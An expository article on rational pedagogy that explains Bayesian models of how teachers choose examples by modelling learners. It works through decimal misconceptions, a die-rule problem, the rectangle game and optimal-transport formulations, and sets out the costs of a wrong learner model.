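# Rational pedagogy: how teachers model what their learners know, and what happens when the model is wrong

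## What a teacher has to know about a learner

Rational pedagogy is the study of teaching as reasoning about another mind. A teacher who knows a concept chooses examples by predicting what a learner will conclude from them. A learner who knows that a teacher chose the examples can conclude more from them than from the same examples found by chance. Psychologists and computer scientists study both the teacher's and the learner's reasoning with mathematical models, laboratory experiments and recordings of real lessons. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) sets out the model that later researchers treat as standard.

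The teacher's prediction depends on what the learner already thinks, which the teacher has to infer because, as Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) write in *When teaching breaks down*, "we cannot see other people's knowledge". The inference can be wrong, and much of the research is about what happens then and how much poor teaching results from such mistakes.

### A true lesson that fails

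Suppose a teacher is showing a class of ten-year-olds how to tell which of two decimals is larger. The teacher writes three true examples on the board: 5.736 is larger than 5.62, 4.4502 is larger than 4.45, and 0.4 is larger than 0.3. The class answers a few similar questions correctly, but the next day a pupil says that 4.63 is larger than 4.8.

This pupil reads the digits after the point as a whole number. The pupil therefore takes 4.63 to be four and 63 parts of some kind and 4.8 to be four and 8 parts, which makes 4.63 seem larger. The examples on the board all fit this rule, because the larger number in the first two pairs is also the longer one, and in the last pair 4 is more than 3 on any reading. The pupil kept the rule after seeing it work in three more cases.

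The lesson is made up, but pupils like this one are common. *Travelling the Road to Expertise* (Stacey, 2005) reported on 3204 Melbourne pupils in Grades 4 to 10, who took the same test of 30 decimal pairs up to seven times. Most of the younger pupils think that a longer decimal is larger, according to the University of Melbourne's *Prevalence and Persistence of Misconceptions*, and most of them soon stop, but some do not. Around 40% of the pupils who chose consistently by length, in either direction, did the same on their next test, on average eight months later. About one in six were still doing it after more than two and a half years of school. Stacey attributes this to such pupils getting a fair number of questions right and putting the wrong ones down to carelessness.

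Ordinary teaching can also hide the mistake. If every decimal in an exercise has two places, a pupil who compares the digits after the point as whole numbers, such as 63 with 80, will always be right. Steinle (2004), in *Changes with Age in Students' Misconceptions of Decimal Numbers*, concluded that many pupils receive teaching that "covers over rather than overcomes their misconceptions".

A teacher can be good at decimals without knowing any of this. Other pupils make the opposite mistake and think the shorter decimal is larger, some because they assume that any number of hundredths is larger than any number of thousandths. Stacey cites a 1985 British survey in which 61% of fifteen-year-olds could pick out the largest of five decimals but only 37% could pick out the smallest. A third of them chose 0.625 as the smallest, although it was the largest. The survey team remarked that very few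 teachers or advisers knew of this error, and admitted that they had not known of it themselves when they began, though presumably all these adults could put five decimals in order.

The table takes five pairs from Stacey's test and gives the reaction of a pupil with each mistake.

| True statement | Pupil who thinks longer is larger | Pupil who thinks hundredths always beat thousandths |
|---|---|---|
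| 4.8 is larger than 4.63 | disagrees | agrees |
| 4.7 is larger than 4.08 | disagrees | agrees |
| 5.736 is larger than 5.62 | agrees | disagrees |
| 4.4502 is larger than 4.45 | agrees | disagrees |
| 0.4 is larger than 0.3 | agrees | agrees |

A statement can only correct a pupil who would have disagreed with it. The teacher in the story needed 4.8 and 4.63. For a classmate with the opposite mistake, that pair would have been useless, and the 5.736 and 5.62 already on the board would have been a good choice. Studying decimals further would not tell the teacher which pair to use, because that depends on what the pupil believes. The teacher needs knowledge of the learner as well as knowledge of the subject, and researchers can measure the two separately. Stacey, Helme and colleagues (2001), in *Preservice teachers' knowledge of difficulties in decimal numeration*, had trainee primary teachers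 take a decimal test, then mark the items they expected pupils to find hard and explain why.

The same thing happens with simpler rules. The computer science paper *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024) considers a student who has to learn the rule "greater than 2" but believes it is "greater than 4". Among whole numbers, only 3 and 4 give different answers under the two rules. A teacher could confirm that 5, 6 and 100 fit the rule, and that 1 does not, without correcting the student's mistake.

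### How an example changes a belief

A hypothesis is one possible answer to the question a learner is trying to settle. For the pupil above, "the longer decimal is larger" is one hypothesis and "compare the digits place by place" is another. The hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses the learner is considering. The prior is how strongly the learner believes each hypothesis before seeing an example, and the posterior is how strongly the learner believes it afterwards.

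Bayes' rule connects them. Write h for a hypothesis and d for the example, or data:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ [the sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′ in the space]

P(h) is the prior and P(h | d) is the posterior. P(d | h), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing this example if the hypothesis were true. Each hypothesis's posterior is its prior multiplied by its likelihood, rescaled so that the posteriors add up to one.

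Suppose the pupil thinks the length rule is 80% likely to be right and place value 20%, and expects one answer in ten on the board to be the wrong way round by mistake. The teacher writes that 4.8 is larger than 4.63. If place value is the right rule, the pupil would expect to see that answer with probability 0.9. If the length rule is right, the answer must be a slip, which has probability 0.1. Multiplying each rule's starting probability by the probability of the answer gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for place value and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the length rule. The posterior probability of place value is therefore 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. A second example of the same sort, such as 4.7 and 4.08, raises it to about 95%.

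By contrast, the example of 5.736 and 5.62 doesn't change the pupil's belief, because both rules predict the answer on the board with probability 0.9. The products are 0.18 and 0.72, so the posterior for place value stays at 0.18 ÷ 0.90, or 20%. Twenty more examples like it wouldn't change that.

### Working out what the learner thinks

To choose between those examples on purpose, a teacher needs some idea of the 80 and the 20. Mentalizing, also called theory of mind, is inferring what another person knows, believes or wants. A teacher uses it to form a learner model, which is a picture of what the learner believes, considers possible and will conclude from an example.

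*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) adopts an influential account that treats mentalizing as planning run backwards. The observer has a rough idea of what people with various beliefs and goals would do, sees what someone actually did, and infers the beliefs and goals that best explain it. Stacey's decimal test is a pencil-and-paper version of this, in which the marker looks at the pattern of answers rather than the total score. A pupil who circles 4.63 as larger than 4.8 and 5.736 as larger than 5.62 is probably judging size by the number of digits.

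A teacher probably has to know how a learner thinks, as well as what the learner answers, because different ways of thinking can produce identical answers. A model of the learner can therefore fit every written answer and still misdescribe the learner's thinking. For example, some pupils put 4.63 above 4.8 but correctly put 4.08 below 4.7. A few of them read 0.63 as 63 tenths and 0.08 as 8 hundredths, which is wrong but shows some grasp of place value. Others read decimals as whole numbers and have also learned that a zero after the point makes a number small. These two groups order decimals in the same way, as the University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* points out, so a teacher has to talk with the pupils to tell them apart.

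A person can also teach without a model of the learner. A teacher who always mixes decimals of different lengths, out of habit or because a textbook recommends it, will eventually use 4.8 and 4.63, so a good example is weak evidence that the teacher was thinking about the learner. For this reason, *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) compares teachers' choices with several kinds of model, including some that infer what the learner knows from what the learner has just done and others that use only features of the task.

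### What a learner model can get wrong

A mismatch is a difference between the teacher's model of the learner and the actual learner. The teacher can be wrong about what the learner believes or considers possible, how the learner's beliefs change, or what the learner thinks the teacher is doing.

Mistakes about what the learner believes are the most familiar. The decimals teacher may have assumed that the class already leaned towards place value and only needed practice. Such errors are to be expected, because people who know something tend to overestimate how obvious it is to people who don't, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. It also matters whether the learner thinks the right answer is unlikely or doesn't have it in their hypothesis space at all. Two well-chosen examples were enough when the prior was 20%, but no example can raise a prior of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies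 the prior by the likelihood. In that case, the teacher first has to get the pupil to consider that digits in different places might be worth different amounts.

*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) simulated people teaching robots that signaled how their learning was going. Some robots started with a bad prior, while others lacked a feature they needed to represent the task. The signals helped the simulated teachers choose more effective examples only when the problem was a bad prior. A robot with a missing feature could not learn the task from any examples, but its signals still let teachers narrow down which feature it lacked.

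A teacher can know exactly what a pupil believes and still misjudge how far an example will move that belief. Suppose a pupil starts with the same 80% and 20% as before, but thinks that four in ten answers on the board are slips. Seeing that 4.8 is larger than 4.63 now raises place value from 20% to only 27%, compared with 69% for the less suspicious pupil. A teacher who expected the bigger jump would move on too early. Learners can also forget, or change their minds in ways quite unlike Bayes' rule. For the learners analysed in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020), a good estimate of the learning rate (how far each example shifts the learner) mattered much more than a good estimate of what the learner knew at the start. It is unclear whether this holds for children, but it is a reason not to equate knowing the learner with knowing what the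 learner already knows.

The teacher also has to know how the learner sees the teacher's intentions. So far the pupil has been a literal learner, who treats the pairs on the board as if nobody had picked them to teach anything. A pedagogical learner also reasons about why the teacher chose them. The same example can support one conclusion if it was drawn by chance from those that fit the concept (random sampling) and another if the teacher chose it to lead the learner to the right hypothesis (pedagogical sampling).

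A pedagogical learner who sees 5.736 and 5.62 reasons that a teacher trying to convey place value would seldom pick a pair in which the longer number is larger, say one time in four, while a teacher trying to convey the length rule would pick such a pair half the time. If the learner starts out giving place value a 20% chance and the length rule 80%, the products are 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and place value falls to about 11%. The teacher's careless choice has misled this more thoughtful learner, though it would have done a literal learner no harm. The reverse also happens, when a teacher picks an example as a hint and the learner treats it as just another example.

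Shafto and colleagues list the hypothesis space, the prior and the likelihood as the things a teacher would need to know perfectly. A learner's suspicion of slips and beliefs about the teacher's purpose both enter through the likelihood, so separating them is partly a matter of convenience. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A learner whose beliefs change slowly may need more examples, while one who has misread the teacher's purpose may need only to hear why the teacher chose those examples.

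### Where the subject came from

The idea that help should fit the learner is much older than the mathematics. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934, gave it a form that teachers still use. His essay *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (translated 2017) describes two children who both test at a mental age of seven. With leading questions and demonstrations, one can solve problems two years ahead of that level and the other only six months ahead. A test of what each can do alone would miss the difference. Vygotsky called the distance between what a child can do alone and with help the zone of proximate development (usually "proximal" in English), and thought that teaching should aim there. He also wrote in the essay that "school never starts in an empty space". The decimals pupil, for example, already knew whole numbers.

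According to Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Western psychologists took up the idea widely only after an English selection of Vygotsky's essays appeared in 1978. By then David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross had coined the word "scaffolding" for temporary help that lets a child do something they can't quite do alone. Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, describes an early test from 1978 in which 32 three-year-olds, in four groups of eight, built a block tower with an adult. In one group the adult adjusted how explicit the help was for each piece according to how the child had managed the last one, and these children later did best on their own. Nobody had measured what the children could do beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start.

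In *Natural pedagogy*, Csibra and Gergely proposed that human infants come prepared to be taught and respond to signals that someone is addressing them. *The cultural evolution of teaching* disputes the evidence for this claim.

The mathematics came from Bayesian cognitive science, which models learning as the updating of beliefs by Bayes' rule. Shafto and colleagues observed that even these models had nearly always assumed that examples reach the learner more or less at random, and they replaced chance with a helpful teacher. Computer scientists had meanwhile been working on machine teaching, the problem of choosing training examples from which a given algorithm will learn a given thing. Experimenters were slower to study teachers. In a 2022 thesis, Stanciu still complained that experimental work in cognitive science had dealt almost exclusively with learners. That has begun to change. *A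 Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (2024) reports that people teaching by example took account of learners' background knowledge and adjusted when learners gave them feedback.

### What "rational" means

In this literature, a rational choice is the best choice given what the teacher believes, and those beliefs can be false. If the decimals teacher was convinced that the class understood place value and needed only a few easy successes, then the three pairs on the board were a sensible choice, even though they were the wrong ones for the class. A rational teacher with a bad learner model can fail as thoroughly as a teacher who picks examples at random, and will probably be more confident in the examples.

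The word "rational" also doesn't imply that anyone calculates explicitly. Shafto and colleagues intend their theory to describe the problem that teachers and learners face and what a good solution would look like. They allow that people may only approximate that solution, and may do so through a mental process that looks nothing like the equations. The amount of deliberate thought that goes into teaching seems to vary from person to person. Harootonian, Niv and colleagues note in *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* that working out the gaps in someone else's knowledge is hard mental work. Some of their participants did it without prompting, but the differences between individuals were robust.

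## Theory: how a rational teacher and learner reason about each other

The pedagogical learner's conclusion from 5.736 and 5.62 in the previous section rested on the guesses that a teacher of place value would pick such a pair with probability 1/4 and a teacher of the length rule with probability 1/2. Shafto and colleagues calculate such probabilities instead of guessing them. Their model has one equation for the teacher and one for the learner, and each depends on the solution to the other.

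### The two equations

Write T(d | h) for the probability that a teacher who wants to convey hypothesis h picks example d, and L(h | d) for how strongly the learner believes h after seeing d. The teacher's equation is:

T(d | h) = L(h | d)^α ÷ [the sum of L(h | d′)^α over every example d′ that fits h]

The teacher predicts how strongly each true example would make the learner believe the right hypothesis, raises that number to the power alpha (α), and picks each example with probability proportional to the result. If one example would leave the learner 80% sure of the right hypothesis and another only 40% sure, a teacher with an alpha of 1 picks the first example twice as often. A higher alpha makes this preference stronger.

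The learner's equation is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choices as the likelihood:

L(h | d) = T(d | h) × P(h) ÷ [the sum of T(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′ in the space]

P(h) is the prior, as before, and T(d | h) takes the place of the literal learner's P(d | h).

### How the source of an example changes its meaning

Suppose a learner is trying to work out a rule that picks out some of the numbers on a die. The learner thinks the rule is equally likely to be "2 or 4" or "even" (2, 4 or 6). The learner then finds out that 2 fits the rule.

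If a friend rolls the die, gets a 2 and reports that it fits, the learner gets no evidence about which rule is right. The chance of rolling a 2 was one in six either way, and both rules allow it, so the learner's belief in "2 or 4" stays at 50%. Psychologists call it weak sampling when someone picks an object without regard to the rule and then labels it correctly.

The friend might instead have drawn the 2 at random from the numbers that fit. This is random sampling, which the literature calls strong sampling. The probability of drawing a 2 is then 1/2 under "2 or 4" and 1/3 under "even", so belief in "2 or 4" rises to 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.33), or 60%. Random sampling favors narrow hypotheses because when fewer examples fit, each one is more likely to be drawn.

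In pedagogical sampling, the friend knows the rule and chose the 2 to help the learner. The learner has to consider what else the friend could have chosen, and ends up 75% confident that the rule is "2 or 4", as the next few paragraphs explain.

Being taught may also change what a learner finds plausible before any example appears. Csibra and Gergely think children expect a teacher to convey general facts about kinds of things, which would change the prior. Shafto and colleagues' own account concerns the likelihood, and they see the two ideas as complementary.

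### A worked example

This example uses the same two rules, with alpha at 1, and starts with a literal learner who assumes random sampling. After seeing either 2 or 4, the learner assigns probability 0.60 to the rule "2 or 4" and 0.40 to "even". After seeing 6, the learner is certain of "even", because 6 doesn't fit "2 or 4".

A teacher who expects this learner conveys "2 or 4" by picking 2 and 4 half the time each, since they work equally well, and this split stays the same in what follows. For "even", the numbers 2, 4 and 6 have weights of 0.40, 0.40 and 1.00, which add up to 1.80. The teacher picks 6 with probability 1.00 ÷ 1.80, or 0.56, and picks 2 and 4 with probability 0.22 each.

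A learner who knows that the teacher works this way will interpret a 2 differently. A teacher of "2 or 4" chooses a 2 with probability 0.50, but a teacher of "even" does so with probability only 0.22. With equal priors, the learner's belief in "2 or 4" becomes 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.22), or 0.69. A teacher who expects the learner to reason this way has even more reason to use 6 for "even", which gives the learner even more reason to think that a 2 means "2 or 4". The table shows successive rounds of this reasoning.

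| Round | Teacher of "even" picks 2 | Teacher of "even" picks 6 | Learner's belief in "2 or 4" after seeing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (random sampling) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Settled | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The last row is a fixed point, so another round would change nothing. If the learner gives "even" a probability of 0.25 after a 2 or a 4, the teacher's weights for 2, 4 and 6 are 0.25, 0.25 and 1.00. The teacher of "even" then picks 6 two times in three and 2 one time in six. Using that one in six in the learner's equation gives a belief in "2 or 4" of 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.17), which is 0.75 again. The two equations can depend on each other because there are values that satisfy both at once.

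The rise from 0.60 to 0.75 comes entirely from the teacher not mentioning 6. If the example had been picked at random, "even" would have produced a 6 only one time in three, so its absence would mean little. A teacher of "even" would have shown 6 two times in three, so the learner can reasonably take its absence as a sign that 6 doesn't fit. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) describe teaching as narrowing the hypotheses that children consider "for better and for worse". The learner's inference depends on an assumption about how the teacher chose the example. A teacher who forgot about 6, or who was planning to get to it later, has misled the learner with a true example.

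When the assumption holds, both teacher and learner benefit. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) measures success as the average probability that the learner infers the hypothesis the teacher had in mind. In the die problem, this probability is 60% when the examples come up by chance and the learner interprets them literally. It rises to 67% when the teacher chooses examples with the literal learner in mind, and to 75% when the pair have settled into the behaviour shown in the last row of the table.

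### Why the teacher doesn't always use the best example

Alpha can be zero or any positive number. When teaching "even" to the literal learner above, a teacher with an alpha of 0 picks 6 a third of the time, the same as chance, so random sampling is a special case of the model. That share rises to 56% at an alpha of 1, 76% at 2 and 98% at 5, and it approaches 100% as alpha grows. Shafto and colleagues kept alpha at 1 for all their results. They also suggest that a learner could judge how helpful a particular teacher is by estimating alpha from that teacher's examples.

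Shafto and colleagues say that always using the best example is ideal for a teacher whose model of the learner is perfect. They favor a softer rule, under which the teacher sometimes uses other examples, because real teachers' models are imperfect and a teacher who only ever uses the best example has no fallback when the model is wrong.

Suppose the learner is also considering "more than 4" (5 or 6), a rule the teacher hasn't thought of. A strict teacher of "even" shows 6 every time. A literal learner finds a 6 more probable under "more than 4" (one in two) than under "even" (one in three), so each repetition moves the learner towards the wrong rule. A teacher who shows 6 only two-thirds of the time has an 87% chance of showing a 2 or a 4 within five examples, and either number would rule out "more than 4".

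Strictness also makes the learner's conclusions more extreme. If the teacher and learner in the die problem both assume an alpha of 2 and keep reasoning about each other, the teacher of "even" ends up always choosing 6, and a learner who sees a 2 becomes certain that the rule is "2 or 4". The learner will always infer the right rule as long as both keep to this arrangement, but if a teacher of "even" carelessly shows a 2, the learner will be certain of the wrong rule.

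### Why the starting point matters

The two equations can have more than one solution. Suppose a teacher of "2 or 4" always shows 2, a teacher of "even" shows either 4 or 6, and a learner who sees a 4 therefore concludes "even". This satisfies both equations, although 4 fits both rules as well as 2 does. The teacher of "2 or 4" avoids 4 because the learner would take it to mean "even", and the learner takes it to mean "even" because a teacher of "2 or 4" avoids it. Swapping the roles of 2 and 4 gives another solution that works equally well.

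Two strangers would have no way of knowing which code to use. Shafto and colleagues solve this problem by specifying how the teacher would choose examples before reasoning about the learner, then starting the rounds of reasoning from there. This initial choice is random. It is weak sampling if the teacher can show examples that don't fit the concept, and otherwise random sampling from the examples that do. Because random sampling treats 2 and 4 alike, every later round does too, so the process always ends at 0.75.

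This is a sensible assumption for people with no history together, but it doesn't follow from rationality. Old friends or a class late in the school year might well start somewhere else, and a teacher and a learner who start from different places may not end up with matching strategies.

### Corners and near misses

The best-known application of the model is the rectangle game. The teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks a few points as inside or outside it. The learner sees only the marked points and has to work out where the rectangle is.

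Shafto and colleagues explain the logic with a smaller version played on a line. Three places in a row are enough to show it. The concept is an unbroken stretch of one, two or three places, which gives six equally likely possibilities, and the teacher labels two of the places. If the stretch covers all three, marking both ends as inside rules out every other possibility. Marking the left end and the middle as inside leaves a literal learner thinking the full stretch and a shorter one are equally likely. After one round of reasoning with alpha at 1, the teacher marks the two ends half the time and each of the other pairs a quarter of the time. If the stretch is only the left-hand place, the teacher should mark the middle as outside, because labeling just the two ends would leave the learner unsure whether the middle is inside.

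The full game works the same way but has far more possibilities. On a six-by-six grid, Shafto and colleagues count 196 rectangles and 5,040 labeled pairs of points. The model predicts that a teacher with two inside points to give will usually put them in opposite corners of the rectangle, and that outside points will be just beyond its edge. Most people who played as teachers did both.

The corners are useful partly because the learner expects them. Two inside points alone can't rule out a larger rectangle. A learner who assumes that the teacher marks corners will draw the tightest rectangle around the points, and a teacher who expects this will mark the corners. Without these assumptions, a learner would need six points to be certain, two inside marking the rectangle's extent and four just outside its edges, and these could take a very long time to come up by chance.

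The value of near misses depends on what the learner can perceive. Shafto and colleagues also modeled a task using semicircles that differed slightly in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Examples close to the boundary were easy to confuse with examples on the other side. When the learner's perception was imprecise but the teacher's aim and equation were unchanged, the modeled teacher favored examples well away from the boundary, as people had in an earlier experiment with these shapes.

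### Whether anyone could reason like this

The model seems to require the teacher and learner to continue reasoning of the form "the teacher thinks that I think that the teacher thinks" until another step changes nothing. Most people lose track after a few steps, so one objection is that nobody thinks this way.

Shafto and colleagues accept that reasoning through the rounds one by one would be extremely demanding, but they offer the model as a description of the solution, not of the mental process. They suggest that people could use memory as a shortcut. Someone who has taught a concept may remember which examples go with it and, when later learning from someone else's examples, recall the concept instead of deriving it. In their experiments, people who had played the teacher first matched more of the model's predictions as learners. That fits the idea, although teaching first could also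 have helped by making people think harder about the task.

The die problem shows why the objection often matters little in practice. The learner's belief rises from 0.60 to 0.69 after one round, over half of the way to 0.75, and to 0.72 after a second. An experimenter would struggle to tell a person who stopped after two rounds from one who had solved the equations.

In other problems, the depth of reasoning matters a lot. Wang and colleagues consider a speaker who can see three apples and says how many are red. If "two are red" literally means at least two, the sentence is also true when all three are red. After one round of reasoning on each side, the listener recovers the right number only half the time on average. If both sides carry the reasoning through to the end, "two" means exactly two and the listener is always right. People understand number words in roughly this way, but presumably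 because they learned the convention as children, which again looks more like memory than recursive reasoning.

If the model describes the solution to the teaching problem, and so finds the best examples, learners should do at least as well with its examples as with examples that people choose. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, had people teach hidden patterns by making necklaces that contained them. The model correctly predicted that teachers would favor simple necklaces, which have fewer alternative interpretations. But learners did best with the necklaces made by human teachers, and less well with those the model generated. The teachers probably knew something about how people interpret necklaces that was missing from the model of the learner. If so, solving the equations more thoroughly would not have fixed the problem.

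### A teacher who is unsure about the learner

So far the teacher has known exactly what the learner believes at the start. In a more general model, the teacher considers several possible learners, assigns a probability to each, and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule when the learner says or does something.

In the decimals lesson, suppose the teacher thinks there is a 60% chance that a pupil believes longer decimals are larger and a 40% chance that the pupil believes shorter ones are. Either pupil initially gives place value a probability of 20%. As the previous section calculated, showing that 4.8 is larger than 4.63 would raise this to 69% for a pupil who thinks longer is larger and leave it at 20% for the other. Showing that 5.736 is larger than 5.62 does the reverse. On average, the probability would be 0.6 × 69% + 0.4 × 20%, or about 49%, after 4.8 and 4.63, and about 40% after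 5.736 and 5.62. With an alpha of 1, the teacher picks 4.8 and 4.63 only 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance.

Now the teacher asks which is larger, 4.7 or 4.08, and the pupil says 4.08. Suppose a pupil who thinks longer decimals are larger would say this nine times in ten, and a pupil with the opposite mistake one time in ten. The probability that this pupil thinks longer decimals are larger rises from 60% to 93%, and the teacher now picks 4.8 and 4.63 about 74% of the time. The pupil learned nothing about decimals from the question, but the teacher is much more likely to choose a useful example next.

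The model in *Toward In-Context Teaching*, called AToM, extends this idea by inferring what a student believed earlier while it chooses examples to make the student's later beliefs correct. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* also gives the learner an active part. In one of its two experiments (312 adults in total), learners gave more feedback when the teacher's examples didn't suit what they already knew. This helps because feedback is most useful to a teacher whose model of the learner is wrong. But the learner has to notice that the examples are unsuitable, and a pupil whose false rule fits every example has no reason to notice.

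### Teaching as moving belief at the least cost

The model can also be written without turn-taking, as an optimal transport problem. Optimal transport means turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Gaspard Monge studied such a problem in 1781, when he asked how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Wang and colleagues apply the idea to teaching, where the teacher has to spread a set of hypotheses over a set of examples.

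The cost to the teacher of using example d for hypothesis h is:

C(d, h) = −log L(h | d) + [the expense of using d]

The first term is zero if the example would make the learner certain of h, and it grows as the learner's belief in h gets weaker. For the literal learner in the die problem, this term is 0 when the teacher uses 6 to convey "even" and −log 0.40, or about 0.92, when the teacher uses 2. The other term covers anything that makes an example awkward to use, and here it is zero for all three numbers. The best plan minimizes the average cost minus a bonus for spreading the choices out. The size of the bonus depends on λ, which acts much like alpha. When λ is high, the bonus is small and the teacher nearly always uses the same example for the same hypothesis.

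The plan also has to respect certain totals. Suppose a teacher gives twelve lessons, half on each rule, and uses each of the three numbers equally often. The best plan is then:

| Lessons on | Show 2 | Show 4 | Show 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2 or 4" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| "even" | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The four lessons with a 6 must all be about "even", which leaves two "even" lessons to divide between 2 and 4. In the bottom row, the teacher of "even" shows 6 in four of six lessons. In the column for 2, three of the four lessons are about "2 or 4", so a learner who sees a 2 should be 75% sure of that rule. The rounds of mutual reasoning reached these same values.

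The two agree because the standard way to compute such a plan matches the back-and-forth between teacher and learner. The method, called the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, adjusts the rows of the table to the right totals, then the columns, and repeats until both are right. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017) had already identified this algorithm with the teacher and learner's reasoning, in which the learner's equation rescales the table across hypotheses and the teacher's rescales it across examples. Rival theories are the same procedure stopped at different points. Machine teaching, for instance, performs a single step and picks the best example.

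Fixing the totals removes the problem of multiple solutions. It rules out the private code in which 2 always stands for "2 or 4", because that code would use 2 in six lessons out of twelve. But a real teacher has no obvious reason to use every example equally often. The cost formula also has a questionable consequence. It gives a false example an infinite cost, so the teacher can never use one. *Rational Teachers Should 'Lie' to Bounded Students* (Ham, Arumugam and colleagues) changes the cost and drops the fixed total for each example, which lets the teacher choose a useful simplification.

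The transport version's main benefit is that it allows proofs about teachers and learners who don't quite agree. Wang and colleagues proved that the best plan changes smoothly with the assumptions behind it, so if the teacher's and learner's assumptions are close enough, their plans will be close too. They also simulated pairs with a hundred hypotheses and a hundred examples, altering 3% of the entries in one partner's table. As the alterations grew larger, pairs who had reasoned to the end kept more of their success than pairs who had stopped after one step.

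The protection weakens as λ rises. A teacher with a very high λ commits to a particular example for each hypothesis, and a slight difference in assumptions can make the learner expect a different pairing. Wang and colleagues found that, in the extreme, the teacher's and learner's plans can be completely mismatched. This gives a more precise reason for the soft rule, which Shafto and colleagues had preferred on general grounds. The proof is less reassuring about ordinary classrooms, where pupil and teacher may disagree about far more than a few entries in a table.

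In *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication*, Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto later made a sharper criticism of the whole family of models. They point out that the teacher and the learner in the transport version compute their plans from the same table and the same totals, so both are solving the same problem, and the model describes a single agent communicating with itself. It leaves out the hard part of communication, which is that neither side can see what the other knows. In the model Hao and colleagues propose, the teacher and the learner each have a range of plans they could adopt, and the ranges may overlap only partly or not at all. If the ranges don't overlap, the two can reach only approximate agreement. The paper leaves open how a teacher and a learner come to share any assumptions in the first place.

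## Theory: what a wrong model of the learner costs

When a teacher is wrong about a learner, the loss depends on what the mistake is. Further teaching corrects some mistakes and makes others worse.

### A rule the teacher missed

Suppose the teacher in the die problem wants to convey "even" and thinks the learner is choosing between "even" and "2 or 4". The teacher shows a 6, expects the learner to be certain, and stops. But the learner also thinks the rule could be "any number from 1 to 6", and started out finding all three rules equally likely. A literal learner treats the 6 as a random draw from the numbers that fit the rule, so it has probability 1/3 under "even", 1/6 under "any number" and 0 under "2 or 4". The learner's belief in "even" is therefore 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/6), or about 0.67.

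A second 6 would raise this to 0.80 and a third to 0.89, so the teacher's main error was to stop too soon. Repetition helps here because the rule the teacher missed is broader than the right one, and under random sampling each repeated example shifts belief toward narrower rules. It hurts when the missed rule is narrower. If the learner's third hypothesis is "more than 4", as in an example from the previous section, belief in "even" is 0.40 after one 6 and only 0.12 after five. A teacher who repeats the example whenever a learner seems unsure will therefore help the first learner and harm the second. Telling the first learner that 3 doesn't fit would settle the question, and showing the second that 2 fits would rule out "more than 4".

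Missing a hypothesis altogether is worse than misjudging how likely the learner finds it. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* analyzes a learner who multiplies a hypothesis's score by a fixed fraction whenever an example contradicts it. Suppose the teacher aims to get the learner's error rate down to ε, and each of the teacher's estimates of the learner's prior lies between (1 − δ₁) and (1 + δ₂) times the true value. The learner's error rate will then be at most:

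ε × (1 + δ₂) ÷ (1 − δ₁)

If every estimate is within 50% of the truth, a teacher aiming for 1% error will get at most 3%. But if the teacher gives no weight to a hypothesis the learner is considering, δ₁ is 1, so the formula divides by zero and gives no bound on the error.

The number of extra examples needed can also be very large. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) imagine, say, 200 items with 100 numerical features each. The features are all positive in half of the items and all negative in the rest. The learner looks at only one feature and has to tell the two groups apart by finding the cutoff at zero. A teacher who knows which feature it is can teach this with two examples, the items whose values on that feature are closest to zero on either side. The researchers choose the values so that each feature has a different closest pair. So a teacher who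 doesn't know which feature the learner uses has to show all 200 items, because leaving one out would let some learner put the cutoff in the wrong place.

Quizzing the learner between examples reduces the problem. In the procedure that Dasgupta and colleagues propose, the teacher looks at the learner's current mistakes and favors examples the learner keeps getting wrong. The number of examples then grows only with the logarithms of the number of items and the number of hypotheses. The teacher still needs to know nothing about the hypothesis space except a limit on its size. But each quiz covers every item, so the procedure suits machines better than people.

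### A hint that nobody gave

In the die problem, a pedagogical learner who sees a 2 takes the absence of a 6 as a hint and assigns a probability of 0.75 to "2 or 4". If the 2 came up at random, the probability should be only 0.60.

The error grows with more examples. Three random draws from "even" will include no 6 about 30% of the time. When that happens, a literal learner is 77% sure of "2 or 4", which is wrong but reasonable given the evidence. A pedagogical learner who treats each number as a separate hint is 96% sure of it.

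A literal learner with a helpful teacher makes the opposite mistake, staying at 0.60 when 0.75 would be justified. After a single 2, the two errors are the same size, but they can have different consequences. Suppose the learner can bet on a rule, winning one point if it is right and losing two if it is wrong, or decline to bet. Betting gains points on average only when the learner should be more than 67% sure. After a 2 or a 4, the pedagogical learner bets and the literal learner declines, while after a 6 both bet on "even". The table shows their average winnings when the two rules are equally common.

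| | Teacher chooses examples to help | Examples come up at random |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical learner | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Literal learner | 0.33 | 0.17 |

A learner limited to these two strategies should bet like the pedagogical learner only if more than half of the examples come from helpful teachers.

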